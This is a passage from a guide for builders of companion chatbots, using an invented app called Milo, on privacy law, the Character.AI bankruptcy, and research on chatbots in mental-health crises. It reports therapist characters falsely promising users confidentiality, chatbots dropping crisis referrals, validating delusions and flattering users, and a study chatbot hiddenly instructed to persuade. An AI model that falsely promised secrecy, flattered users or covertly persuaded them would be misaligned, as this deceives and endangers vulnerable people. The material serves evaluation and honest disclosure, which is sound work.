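If Ruth told a licensed therapist about the antidepressants, the therapist would have a professional duty to keep it confidential, with exceptions such as a serious danger to someone. US federal courts and the states also recognise a psychotherapist's privilege, which generally lets a patient stop a court from forcing the therapist to reveal what she said in treatment. The Supreme Court established the federal privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The privilege depends on a relationship with a qualified person, and Milo isn't one, even if he sounds like a therapist.

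The main US health-privacy law usually doesn't help either. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their data, and contractors that handle patient information for them. It protects a sentence about antidepressants in a doctor's files, but usually not the same sentence in a companion app's database. If a hospital offered Milo to its patients, the builder might become one of the hospital's contractors, and HIPAA could then apply.

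In an earlier study, Kwesi and others interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for mental health, and found that participants mistakenly thought HIPAA covered these conversations as it would cover a therapist's. Interviews with 21 people can't show how common this mistake is, but they suggest why people make it. Participants took the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that it was accountable as a human professional is.

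Some laws do protect users' chats, so a builder shouldn't tell users that none do. The FTC can act against companies that break their privacy promises, several states protect health information held by ordinary companies, and Utah restricts what therapy chatbots may share. In the European Union, general data protection law applies to companion apps and gives health information extra protection.

Italy's data protection authority used European data protection law against Luka, the American company behind Replika. It blocked the app from processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and announced a €5 million fine in May 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of people's data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no effective age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. The law requires a company to explain each purpose separately,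 so one broad sentence about providing and improving the service is not enough. A company that has traced how a message moves through its systems already has most of the information it needs to comply.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Most privacy policies include a clause about what happens if the company is sold. Few users have reason to think about it, but Character.AI's users did when the company behind the app filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed high legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, excluding users' chats. Character.AI put the rest of the business up for auction.

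The data Character.AI planned to auction included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included IP addresses, location-related information and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

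Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal information to outsiders on the day it files, the company generally can't sell that information unless the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. The court can approve the sale only after a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge, has been appointed. It must also consider whether the sale would break other laws.

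Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the sale, so the law didn't require an ombudsman, though it was willing to accept one in some circumstances. Under the policy's "Business Transfers" clause, the company could "disclose certain information" in connection with a merger or a sale of its assets. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected that the clause was ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing information but not selling or transferring it. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes both the clause and the objection.

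The Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was already trying to sell its assets. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Trustee wanted the company to explain what earlier versions contained and how it had told users about the changes. Someone who joined in 2024 might have agreed to quite different terms.

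The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected more strongly, arguing that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and chats written by minors. California's attorney general added that the company had promised users it wouldn't sell their data. According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

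The first proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid the next day. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company asked to keep the buyer's financial backer secret, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors, an investment firm. The contract, signed on 16 November, required a court order transferring the chats without asking users for further consent. Character.AI made several privacy promises in the contract, but Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that they expired when the sale closed and that the buyer had not committed to any privacy rules after that.

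Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The US Trustee had appointed an ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, in November. As of 5 December 2026, the sale was not final, and the judge was due to consider it on 7 and 8 December.

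In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer", arguing that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the app and existing users would keep their characters and chats. This argument is serious, because deleting everyone's data would also delete companions that some users would grieve for. But it doesn't settle what else the new owner may do with the chats.

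The company also stated that no accounts belonging to under-18s would transfer, which would remove the largest objection to the original plan but may leave two gaps. First, the attorneys general wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, and a 19-year-old's account could still contain what she typed at 15. Second, the sale includes the AI models, and Jones points out that removing children's conversations from the database wouldn't prove that the models had retained nothing from them. The FTC has previously ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including children's data collected through Kurbo, a weight-loss programme.

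Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Smalley that, at a minimum, companies should need users to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. A builder can adopt that rule while it is still solvent. An explicit ban on transferring chats without the user's consent would also put the user in a stronger position in bankruptcy than a vague clause, because the ban triggers the extra protections. But the builder can't honestly promise that the rule will hold, since a court could still approve a transfer.

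### Chatbots that promise secrecy

Character.AI's characters had also talked to users about privacy. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, tested five of the app's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), all five told the researcher that the conversation was confidential. One replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," and added that this was a promise.

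The company's written policy allowed it to disclose information in a sale, so anyone who relied on the therapist character's answer was misinformed. Correcting the policy would not have helped a user who had asked in the chat and received a clear answer. The app warned that everything characters said was made up, but a user can't tell from a general warning which of the therapist's statements to disbelieve, or who can read the chat.

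The way these products work makes this failure predictable. A model that plays a therapist writes what a therapist would probably write, and real therapists assure their clients of confidentiality. The model has no access to the company's retention schedule unless the builder includes it in the instructions. A loyal-friend character such as Milo has the same problem. If Ruth asks whether he'll tell anyone about the antidepressants, "Never, this is our secret" fits the character.

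Washington's rule against contradicting the AI notice may not cover a promise of secrecy. General consumer-protection law might, because a false promise of confidentiality could easily affect what a person reveals. The problem was already public before the January report, because the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups had complained the previous June about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that promised confidentiality.

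Such promises may matter most to people in distress. If a survey of people with suicidal thoughts found that a chatbot's promises of confidentiality correlated with greater reliance on it at r = 0.3 (an invented figure), the relationship would be modest, with differences in one measure accounting for 9% of the differences in the other (0.3² = 0.09). The promises might make people feel safe enough to rely on the chatbot. But people who already rely on it have more conversations, and so more chances to receive a promise, and they may ask about privacy more often because they have more to hide. Some products may also have warm, intimate characters that both promise secrecy and attract reliance. Researchers would have to vary the promise at random to separate these explanations, but a builder doesn't need to wait for that experiment before removing a false promise.

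The builder can write a fixed answer to questions about privacy and have the app show it instead of a reply generated by Milo. The builder should also test indirect questions, such as "Can I tell you something?" and "You won't tell my sister, will you?", because a filter that matches only the word "privacy" would miss both.

### A short privacy statement

Milo's builder could show the following before Ruth's first message and again when she asks who can see her chats. The practices and periods are invented.

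> What you tell Milo is not legally confidential in the way therapy is. We store your chats and the notes Milo keeps about you. Software scans every chat for signs of danger, and our safety staff read some of the chats it flags. Another company, Northgate AI, runs Milo's model and keeps your messages for up to 30 days. We don't train AI on your chats unless you turn that on, and we don't share your chats or your use of Milo with advertisers. When you delete a chat, we erase it and Milo's notes from it within 30 days, and from backups within 90, unless a court makes us keep the chat. A court can also make us hand over chats. If our company is sold, your chats go to the new owner only if you agree, although a bankruptcy court could overrule this.

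Each claim depends on facts that the person writing the statement may not know. A lawyer might copy "30 days" from a supplier's website without learning that the supplier keeps flagged messages for longer.

| Claim | What the builder must verify |
|---|---|
| Not legally confidential | Whether any version of Milo reaches patients through a hospital, clinic or insurer, where other rules may apply |
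| Safety staff read some chats | Who has permission to open chats, including contractors and engineers, and who has actually done so |
| Northgate keeps messages for 30 days | The signed contract, including exceptions for flagged messages, human review and training |
| No training without permission | Whether earlier models used old chats, and whether clicking thumbs-up sends the conversation to a training set |
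| Nothing goes to advertisers | What the app transmits while someone uses it, including data sent by other companies' code |
| Deletion within 30 and 90 days | Every place that holds a copy, including memory notes, logs, support tickets and backups |
| Consent before a sale | Whether the full privacy policy contains the same rule, and whether any lender has a claim on user data |
| The whole statement | Whether Milo contradicts it when users ask about secrecy |

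The builder can check several of these with one test. An employee creates an ordinary account and tells Milo an invented secret containing a phrase that nobody else would type, such as "my heron is called Algebra". Engineers then search for the phrase in every database, log and support tool, and ask suppliers to search theirs. The employee deletes the chat, and the engineers search again 30 and 90 days later. If a backup still contains the phrase after 90 days, the builder has to fix the backup or change the statement.

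## Stating how the product fails in crises and other serious situations

Milo's builder also has to test how Milo answers someone who is thinking about suicide. There is evidence that products like Milo give harmful or wrong responses in six recurring ways. The chatbot may miss or mishandle a suicidal message, and its safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer. It may reinforce a delusion, claim to be a therapist, give unsafe medical advice, or forget or misremember what the user told it. Researchers have tested the first three much more thoroughly than the others.

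### How many users may be in danger

The most widely cited estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a dangerously elevated mood). Some people are in more than one group. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the October rates still held, about 1.35 million people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 were showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

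OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when what is being measured is so rare. Suppose 3,000 of a product's 2 million users are planning suicide, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 2,700 people correctly and about 20,000 wrongly, so a builder that counted flags would report more than seven times the true number of users planning suicide.

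With its users' consent, Milo's builder should have clinicians check a sample of their flagged and unflagged conversations instead of using ChatGPT's rates. People who talk to a companion at one in the morning may differ a lot from people who want help with a spreadsheet.

### Missed and mishandled suicidal messages

Current chatbots nearly always respond to a plain statement of suicidal thoughts by recommending help, but they differ in what they do when the user refuses. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. The simulated user then refused up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through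 an average of 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave the user crisis numbers. The user preferred to keep talking to Claude, which replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Milo told Ruth almost the same thing. Claude also asked whether the user was safe, as the Claude models did in nearly every reply after a user refused a referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash was far more persistent with referrals, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be, so a builder shouldn't present a high referral count as proof of safety.

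Two other results are harder to defend. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare consecutive versions, the newer version gave up sooner. A builder therefore can't assume that upgrading its model has made Milo safer in a crisis.

Many people hint at suicide instead of stating it. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a test of an older model, DeepSeek-R1, which responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out something the clinicians had specified, such as the right crisis service for that person.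 The best model did so in 15.9%.

Most of these tests use the model through an API, without a companion's persona. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to Milo's situation. It tested the public versions of Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants between May and July 2026. A language model simulated six people, from a teenager to an elderly person, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked all 960 conversations for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or drawing the user away from other people.

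The companion apps averaged 15.1 marks per 20-turn conversation and the general assistants 5.0. The assistants varied widely, from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3, which did about as badly as the companion apps. The companion apps were also more likely to glorify suicide, encourage the next step or supply harmful information when the simulated user was planning suicide than when the user only had suicidal thoughts.

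The exact numbers may be inaccurate. One of the Character.AI characters, "Bully Cheerleader", was chosen because it was hostile. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours and mostly agreed with them, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. All six personas were written for Singapore, and some chatbots may handle local phrasing badly. Even so, the gap between the companions and the best assistants is too large for a companion builder to rely on its model supplier's test results.

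### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations. That October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen to be difficult.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how safe ChatGPT had become. A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements.

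The May update included "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and only for serious safety concerns. If Milo's builder adopts something similar, it must mention such notes in its privacy statement.

The length of a conversation can matter even if no single reply looks terrible. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes how a chatbot can repeatedly comfort someone until they depend on it, without obviously breaking a rule. On *DistressBench*, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several turns. Clinicians couldn't reliably agree on which turns were at fault, so the benchmark doesn't show why the scores dropped.

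### Reinforcing delusions

A chatbot that tends to agree with its user is especially dangerous when the user has a delusion, a false belief held firmly despite the evidence. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's "mental health" test checks replies to people who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania.

In October 2025, OpenAI's automated graders rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, up from 27% for the version released that August. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, 39% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgments across OpenAI's mental health tests, so even expert grades are quite uncertain.

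More recent scores come from system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with new models. *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two voice models. On difficult prompts taken from real conversations, the models gave acceptable replies in 90% and 84% of mental health cases and in 96% and 92% of self-harm cases. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor on every safety test. The tests include self-harm conversations where no single message reveals the danger, and a separate set for users under 18 that covers emotional reliance.

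These scores are most useful for comparing versions on the same test. They don't show how often Astra fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI builds the tests around cases that earlier models got wrong and tests Astra without the separate safeguards in the finished product.

### Therapist claims, medical advice and memory

Consumer groups have documented therapist characters that promise confidentiality, but there is less evidence on how often companions claim to be qualified. Liao and colleagues included a Character.AI "Therapist" in their study, but their list of harmful behaviours covered substituting for professional care and not claiming a licence. Milo's builder can easily test for such claims by asking Milo a hundred times, in different ways and at different points in a conversation, whether he is a therapist, where he trained and whether Ruth can stop seeing her own therapist. A clinician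 should grade the answers to the last question, but almost anyone could grade the others.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest recent audit of mental health advice from chatbots. It asked 41 models to recommend treatment for 19 cases, such as depression and panic disorder, written in the voice of a clinician, a family member or the patient. A language model judged that 85% of the 35,055 responses recommended consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer that the chatbot was not qualified to give medical advice.

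Models told users who seemed to be patients or family members to see a professional in 95% of responses and gave them the disclaimer in 14%. For users who seemed to be clinicians, the figures were 66% and 6%. The disclaimer rate also varied widely by model. Twenty-one models gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of responses, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it to patients in 91%. The 85% figure for recommending a professional may be somewhat high, because in a sample of 200 responses the judge found that recommendation in 85% and human readers found it in 74%.

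Neither percentage measures whether the advice was safe. Flathers and colleagues deliberately used no answer key, because experts often disagree about treatment, so the audit gives no error rate. A chatbot could tell Ruth to see a doctor and, in the same reply, congratulate her on stopping her antidepressants. To measure unsafe advice, the builder needs a narrower test of questions on which clinicians agree that certain answers are dangerous. Questions about stopping medication, combining it with alcohol or ignoring chest pain would be a reasonable start.

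The evidence on memory failures is mostly anecdotal. One person in a survey of chatbot users reported feeling worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it. False memories could do more harm, for instance if Milo's notes recorded that Ruth had gone back on her medication when she had only talked about it. In OpenAI's evaluation, its safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. A builder can tell Milo 50 facts, correct ten later, and check after a week which facts Milo has kept, lost or invented.

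### What people at risk met and wanted

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) reported that survey, which covered 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another mental health problem within the past year. About half had had suicidal thoughts. Since 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, most weren't turning to AI for lack of care. Their most common reason for using it was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person.

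Three-quarters of participants often found the conversations helpful, and only 3% often found them harmful. But 54% had experienced at least one of three dangerous behaviours: the chatbot encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among people with them, and 19 of 21 among those who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Nearly three-quarters of all participants had encountered sycophancy, and 81.2% had received generic or repetitive replies.

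People who used chatbots more often were no more likely to report the dangerous behaviours, so heavy use doesn't explain the pattern. People in more serious trouble may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly, or they may remember bad replies better. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it left out anyone too badly harmed by a chatbot to take part. Its results still suggest that an average rate across all users will understate the risk to those most in danger.

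Participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest of seven qualities, with 87.6% calling it very or extremely important. They rated warmth lowest, but still as important. Of six possible replies to someone with suicidal thoughts, they preferred one that acknowledged the person and then gave standard crisis resources. They disagreed sharply about being connected to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. People with more signs of risk had a weaker preference for referrals over continued conversation.

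Nearly all the people whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help approved of the suggestion, but they were no more likely to have contacted a professional afterwards. People whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. This is only a correlation, but a builder that knows only how many referrals it made shouldn't tell users that its crisis protocol gets people help. The builder should tell users what Milo will do, because someone who fears being handed over to a stranger may otherwise say nothing.

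### Why "95% safe" is misleading

Suppose 0.15% of Milo's 2 million weekly users, or 3,000 people, show signs of suicidal planning each week. If 95% of them get a safe reply, 150 do not. The same result sounds reassuring when described as "95% safe" and like an emergency when described as "150 people a week get an unsafe reply when they may be planning suicide."

The count can also mislead. At the same rates, an app with 20,000 users would have one or two such cases a week and look much safer than Milo, although it would be just as dangerous to each person in crisis. An honest statement to regulators or the public therefore needs both the rate and the estimated number of people.

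It must also state what the 95% measures. If 95% is the share of replies that are safe, and each person receives ten replies during the crisis, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. About 1,200 of the 3,000 people would then get at least one unsafe reply. This assumes that failures are independent. In practice they probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer people would get an unsafe reply, but the builder can find out how many only by scoring whole conversations.

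"Unsafe" also covers failures of very different severity. Of the 150 people, perhaps 140 got a kind reply without a crisis number and ten got a reply encouraging them to die. The builder should report these separately, because if it reports only a total, it can improve its score by fixing only the milder failure.

The estimate is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the 95% came from 190 safe results in 200 test conversations. The simple margin-of-error formula works poorly this close to 100%, so the builder should use the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. It runs from 91% to 97%, which means between about 80 and 270 people a week would get an unsafe reply. If the share of users planning suicide could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.2%, the range widens to roughly 55 to 360. Reporting "probably somewhere between 50 and 350 people a week" is much more honest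 than reporting 150.

### Choosing the test conversations

The calculation works only if the test conversations resemble those of real users in crisis, and most published tests aren't designed to. Results for OpenAI's voice models show how much the choice of prompts matters. On emotional reliance, the main model scored 91% on artificial prompts, up from 72% for its predecessor. On prompts from real conversations, it scored 82%, down from 88%, though the drop could be due to chance. A builder that published only the results on artificial prompts would be advertising an improvement its users might never see.

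In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared published tests with real use of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. On the tests, Ash's failure rates for suicide and self-harm ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%. The researchers then examined 20,000 conversations from consenting users. Clinicians found three mentions of self-harm where Ash had failed to provide crisis resources, but no such failures in cases of suicide risk.

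Those three cases are 0.015% of all conversations, but 0.38% of the conversations that an AI judge had flagged for possible suicide or self-harm. The second figure is much closer to what a person in danger needs to know. Both figures are minimums, because the clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged and Ash's own detector had missed. The comparison with the tests isn't quite fair, because the researchers tested Ash's model without its separate safety software, which was running during real use.

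Milo's builder needs both difficult test conversations, which can reveal failures before anyone gets hurt, and reviews of real conversations, which can show how common those failures are. Clinicians should write the test conversations. These should include hints as well as plain statements, users who refuse help or change the subject, and the languages that Milo's users speak. Testers should use the ordinary Milo app, with its persona and memory switched on.

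The builder should also report results for short and long conversations separately. Suppose Milo responds safely in 98% of short crisis conversations and 80% of long ones. If nine-tenths of the test conversations are short, the combined rate is about 96%. If the builder published only that rate, Ruth, who talks to Milo for two hours a night, would not learn that the rate for conversations like hers is 80%.

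### Describing a failure without explaining how to cause it

Describing Milo's failures too precisely could help someone get around the safeguards. The builder should tell users in which situations Milo fails, what might happen and what to do instead. It should leave out the exact wording that got past a filter, the number of messages after which a safeguard weakened and any harmful text Milo produced. Outside auditors and the company that supplies the model need those details, and the builder can share them confidentially.

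With invented results, the public statement might read:

> Milo is not a crisis service. In October we tested him on 200 short and 200 long conversations in which someone was thinking about suicide. He failed to offer proper help in 4 of the short conversations and 12 of the long ones. He missed hints more often than plain statements. If you might hurt yourself, contact someone who can help now. In the US, you can call or text 988 at any time.

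This sentence gives Ruth a reason to speak plainly. Someone who wants to avoid detection could learn from it that hints are less likely to trigger a referral, but it reveals little because people in distress already hint. Listing the hints that Milo had missed would be riskier and wouldn't help her any further.

Many companies disclose only that their product is unsuitable for crises. Woebot, an early therapy-style chatbot, acknowledged this on its website. But *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) found that Woebot published no accuracy figures, despite claiming to test accuracy continuously, and that important information was buried deep in its materials.

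### Failures that a warning can't excuse

A warning can protect a user only if she recognises that it applies to her and can act on it. Someone who believes aircraft are stealing her thoughts doesn't think she has a delusion, so she will assume "Milo may reinforce delusions" is about other people. Someone close to suicide may not remember a notice she read months earlier, or may no longer care. The builder must fix failures like these, because disclosing them makes the people least able to protect themselves responsible for doing so.

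Builders can often fix these failures. In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians and sent sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimated that replies that didn't meet its standards fell by 65% to 80%. A small builder can't do all of that, but it can replace Milo's reply with a fixed message written by clinicians, limit the length of conversations or run a detector that doesn't depend on Milo.

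The table shows where the line might fall for each failure mode.

| Failure mode | What the builder can disclose | What requires repair or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal messages | The rate of missed hints and incomplete referrals that remains after repair | Milo encourages suicide, supplies a method or discourages the user from getting help |
| Long conversations | A small measured drop in safety | A large drop, until which time the builder limits their length |
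| Delusions | That Milo may fail to notice a delusion | Milo confirms or adds to one |
| Therapist claims | That Milo has no clinical training | Milo claims a licence or tells the user to leave her therapist |
| Medical advice | That Milo can't examine the user or see her records | Milo tells users to stop prescribed medication or recommends a dangerous dose |
| Memory | That Milo's notes may be incomplete or wrong | Milo loses track of a recent suicidal message or invents medical facts |

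Even if Milo encourages suicide in none of 1,000 test conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or nine of the 3,000 people each week. The builder therefore needs a second safeguard as well as a good test result, and should disclose the remaining risk even after a successful repair.

If the builder can't repair such a failure quickly, it should withdraw whatever causes it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The cause might be a therapist character, the memory feature, access for minors or the latest version of the model. Withdrawing Milo altogether would take away something many users value, and some would grieve, so the builder should remove only as much as it must to stop the harm. It should also decide before testing which results would lead it to withdraw something, because a company that has already announced a launch date will find it much easier to write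 a warning instead.

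## Wording, placing and testing a disclosure

Milo's builder now has an accurate sentence about how often Milo sides with users who are in the wrong. It still has to decide where Ruth will see that sentence and find out whether reading it helps her. The most direct evidence, a warning-label experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues published in June 2026, is discouraging.

### What the warning labels changed

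The researchers recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each participant had been in a dispute like one of four the researchers described, such as one over leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and not to propose any action, such as an apology, unless the participant asked about one.

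Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw the sycophancy label, which said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the impact label, which repeated this and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

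The AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Compared with people who saw no banner, those who saw the sycophancy label trusted the chatbot's moral qualities less (d = −0.18), found it less objective (−0.11) and were less inclined to use it again (−0.15). The impact label had similar effects, so its extra sentence about harm added little. All these effects are small. At d = −0.15, there is only about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the sycophancy label would be less inclined to use the chatbot again than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner.

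The researchers also asked participants whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. A useful label would lower the first column of this table and raise the second. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Label | Belief in being right (d) | Willingness to repair (d) |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
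| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the labels reliably changed how people saw their own quarrel, though they may still have some effect. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the interval ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. By that standard, the impact label was ineffective for willingness to repair, but not for belief in being right, where a benefit of 0.20 is still possible. The sycophancy label could not be called ineffective on either measure.

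Even a benefit of 0.20 would be modest. If answers had a spread of about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale (an assumed figure), it would equal 0.3 points. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, a sycophantic chatbot made people about one point surer that they were right, compared with a chatbot that didn't take their side. With the assumed spread, the best label would undo less than a third of that increase.

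Each participant had one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the participant's side. The participants were online volunteers, mostly aged 25 to 44, and they reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. Ruth, by contrast, has been talking to Milo for months. A warning might help her more, because she has had time to notice the pattern it describes, or less, because she trusts Milo.

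Two other studies support this. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) studied warnings about sycophancy in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, the warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who weigh evidence perfectly rationally. A sycophantic chatbot could still lead them to dangerous confidence in a false belief, even when they knew that it might be sycophantic. A simulation can't show what real people do, but this one identifies a problem that reading the warning more carefully wouldn't solve, which is that someone who knows Milo sometimes flatters her still can't tell whether he is doing it now.

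### A disclosure that did reduce influence

A different kind of notice has worked much better, though in politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for one of 60 policies with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

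People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and people who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1. A third group moved only 6.3 points. They saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This group also silently argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they didn't end the conversation early.

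The AI label gave participants no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. The card with the instructions gave people information they could not have guessed about the conversation they were about to have. Fact-checkers' warnings on social media are similarly specific, since each identifies a particular post as false. Martel and Rand (2024) found that such warnings reduced belief in false posts by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%.

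The sycophancy label was vaguer than either. It said that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, although this chatbot had been instructed to take their side every time. A blunter label might have had more effect, but wording can't remove another difference between the experiments. Most people are willing to resist a political campaign once they know to expect it, whereas Ruth has little wish to resist Milo when he tells her what she already hopes is true.

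Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons why their labels failed. The labels didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and sycophancy may influence people through those feelings. People also tend to believe that a bias affects others more than themselves. And a warning may reassure people that they understand how the chatbot works, which could make them rely on it more.

The card in the political experiment combined several pieces of information, so nobody knows which one mattered, and its effect may fade once people have seen it many times. For Milo, the closest parallel is a message with a commercial purpose. If a line under his goodnight message read "Sent automatically to encourage you to come back", Ruth would learn of an intention she might not otherwise suspect. The builder could test whether the line changes how she responds.

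### Whether reminders can do harm

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that telling users they are talking to a machine could fail to help them and even cause harm. The article interprets other people's research and reports no new experiment.

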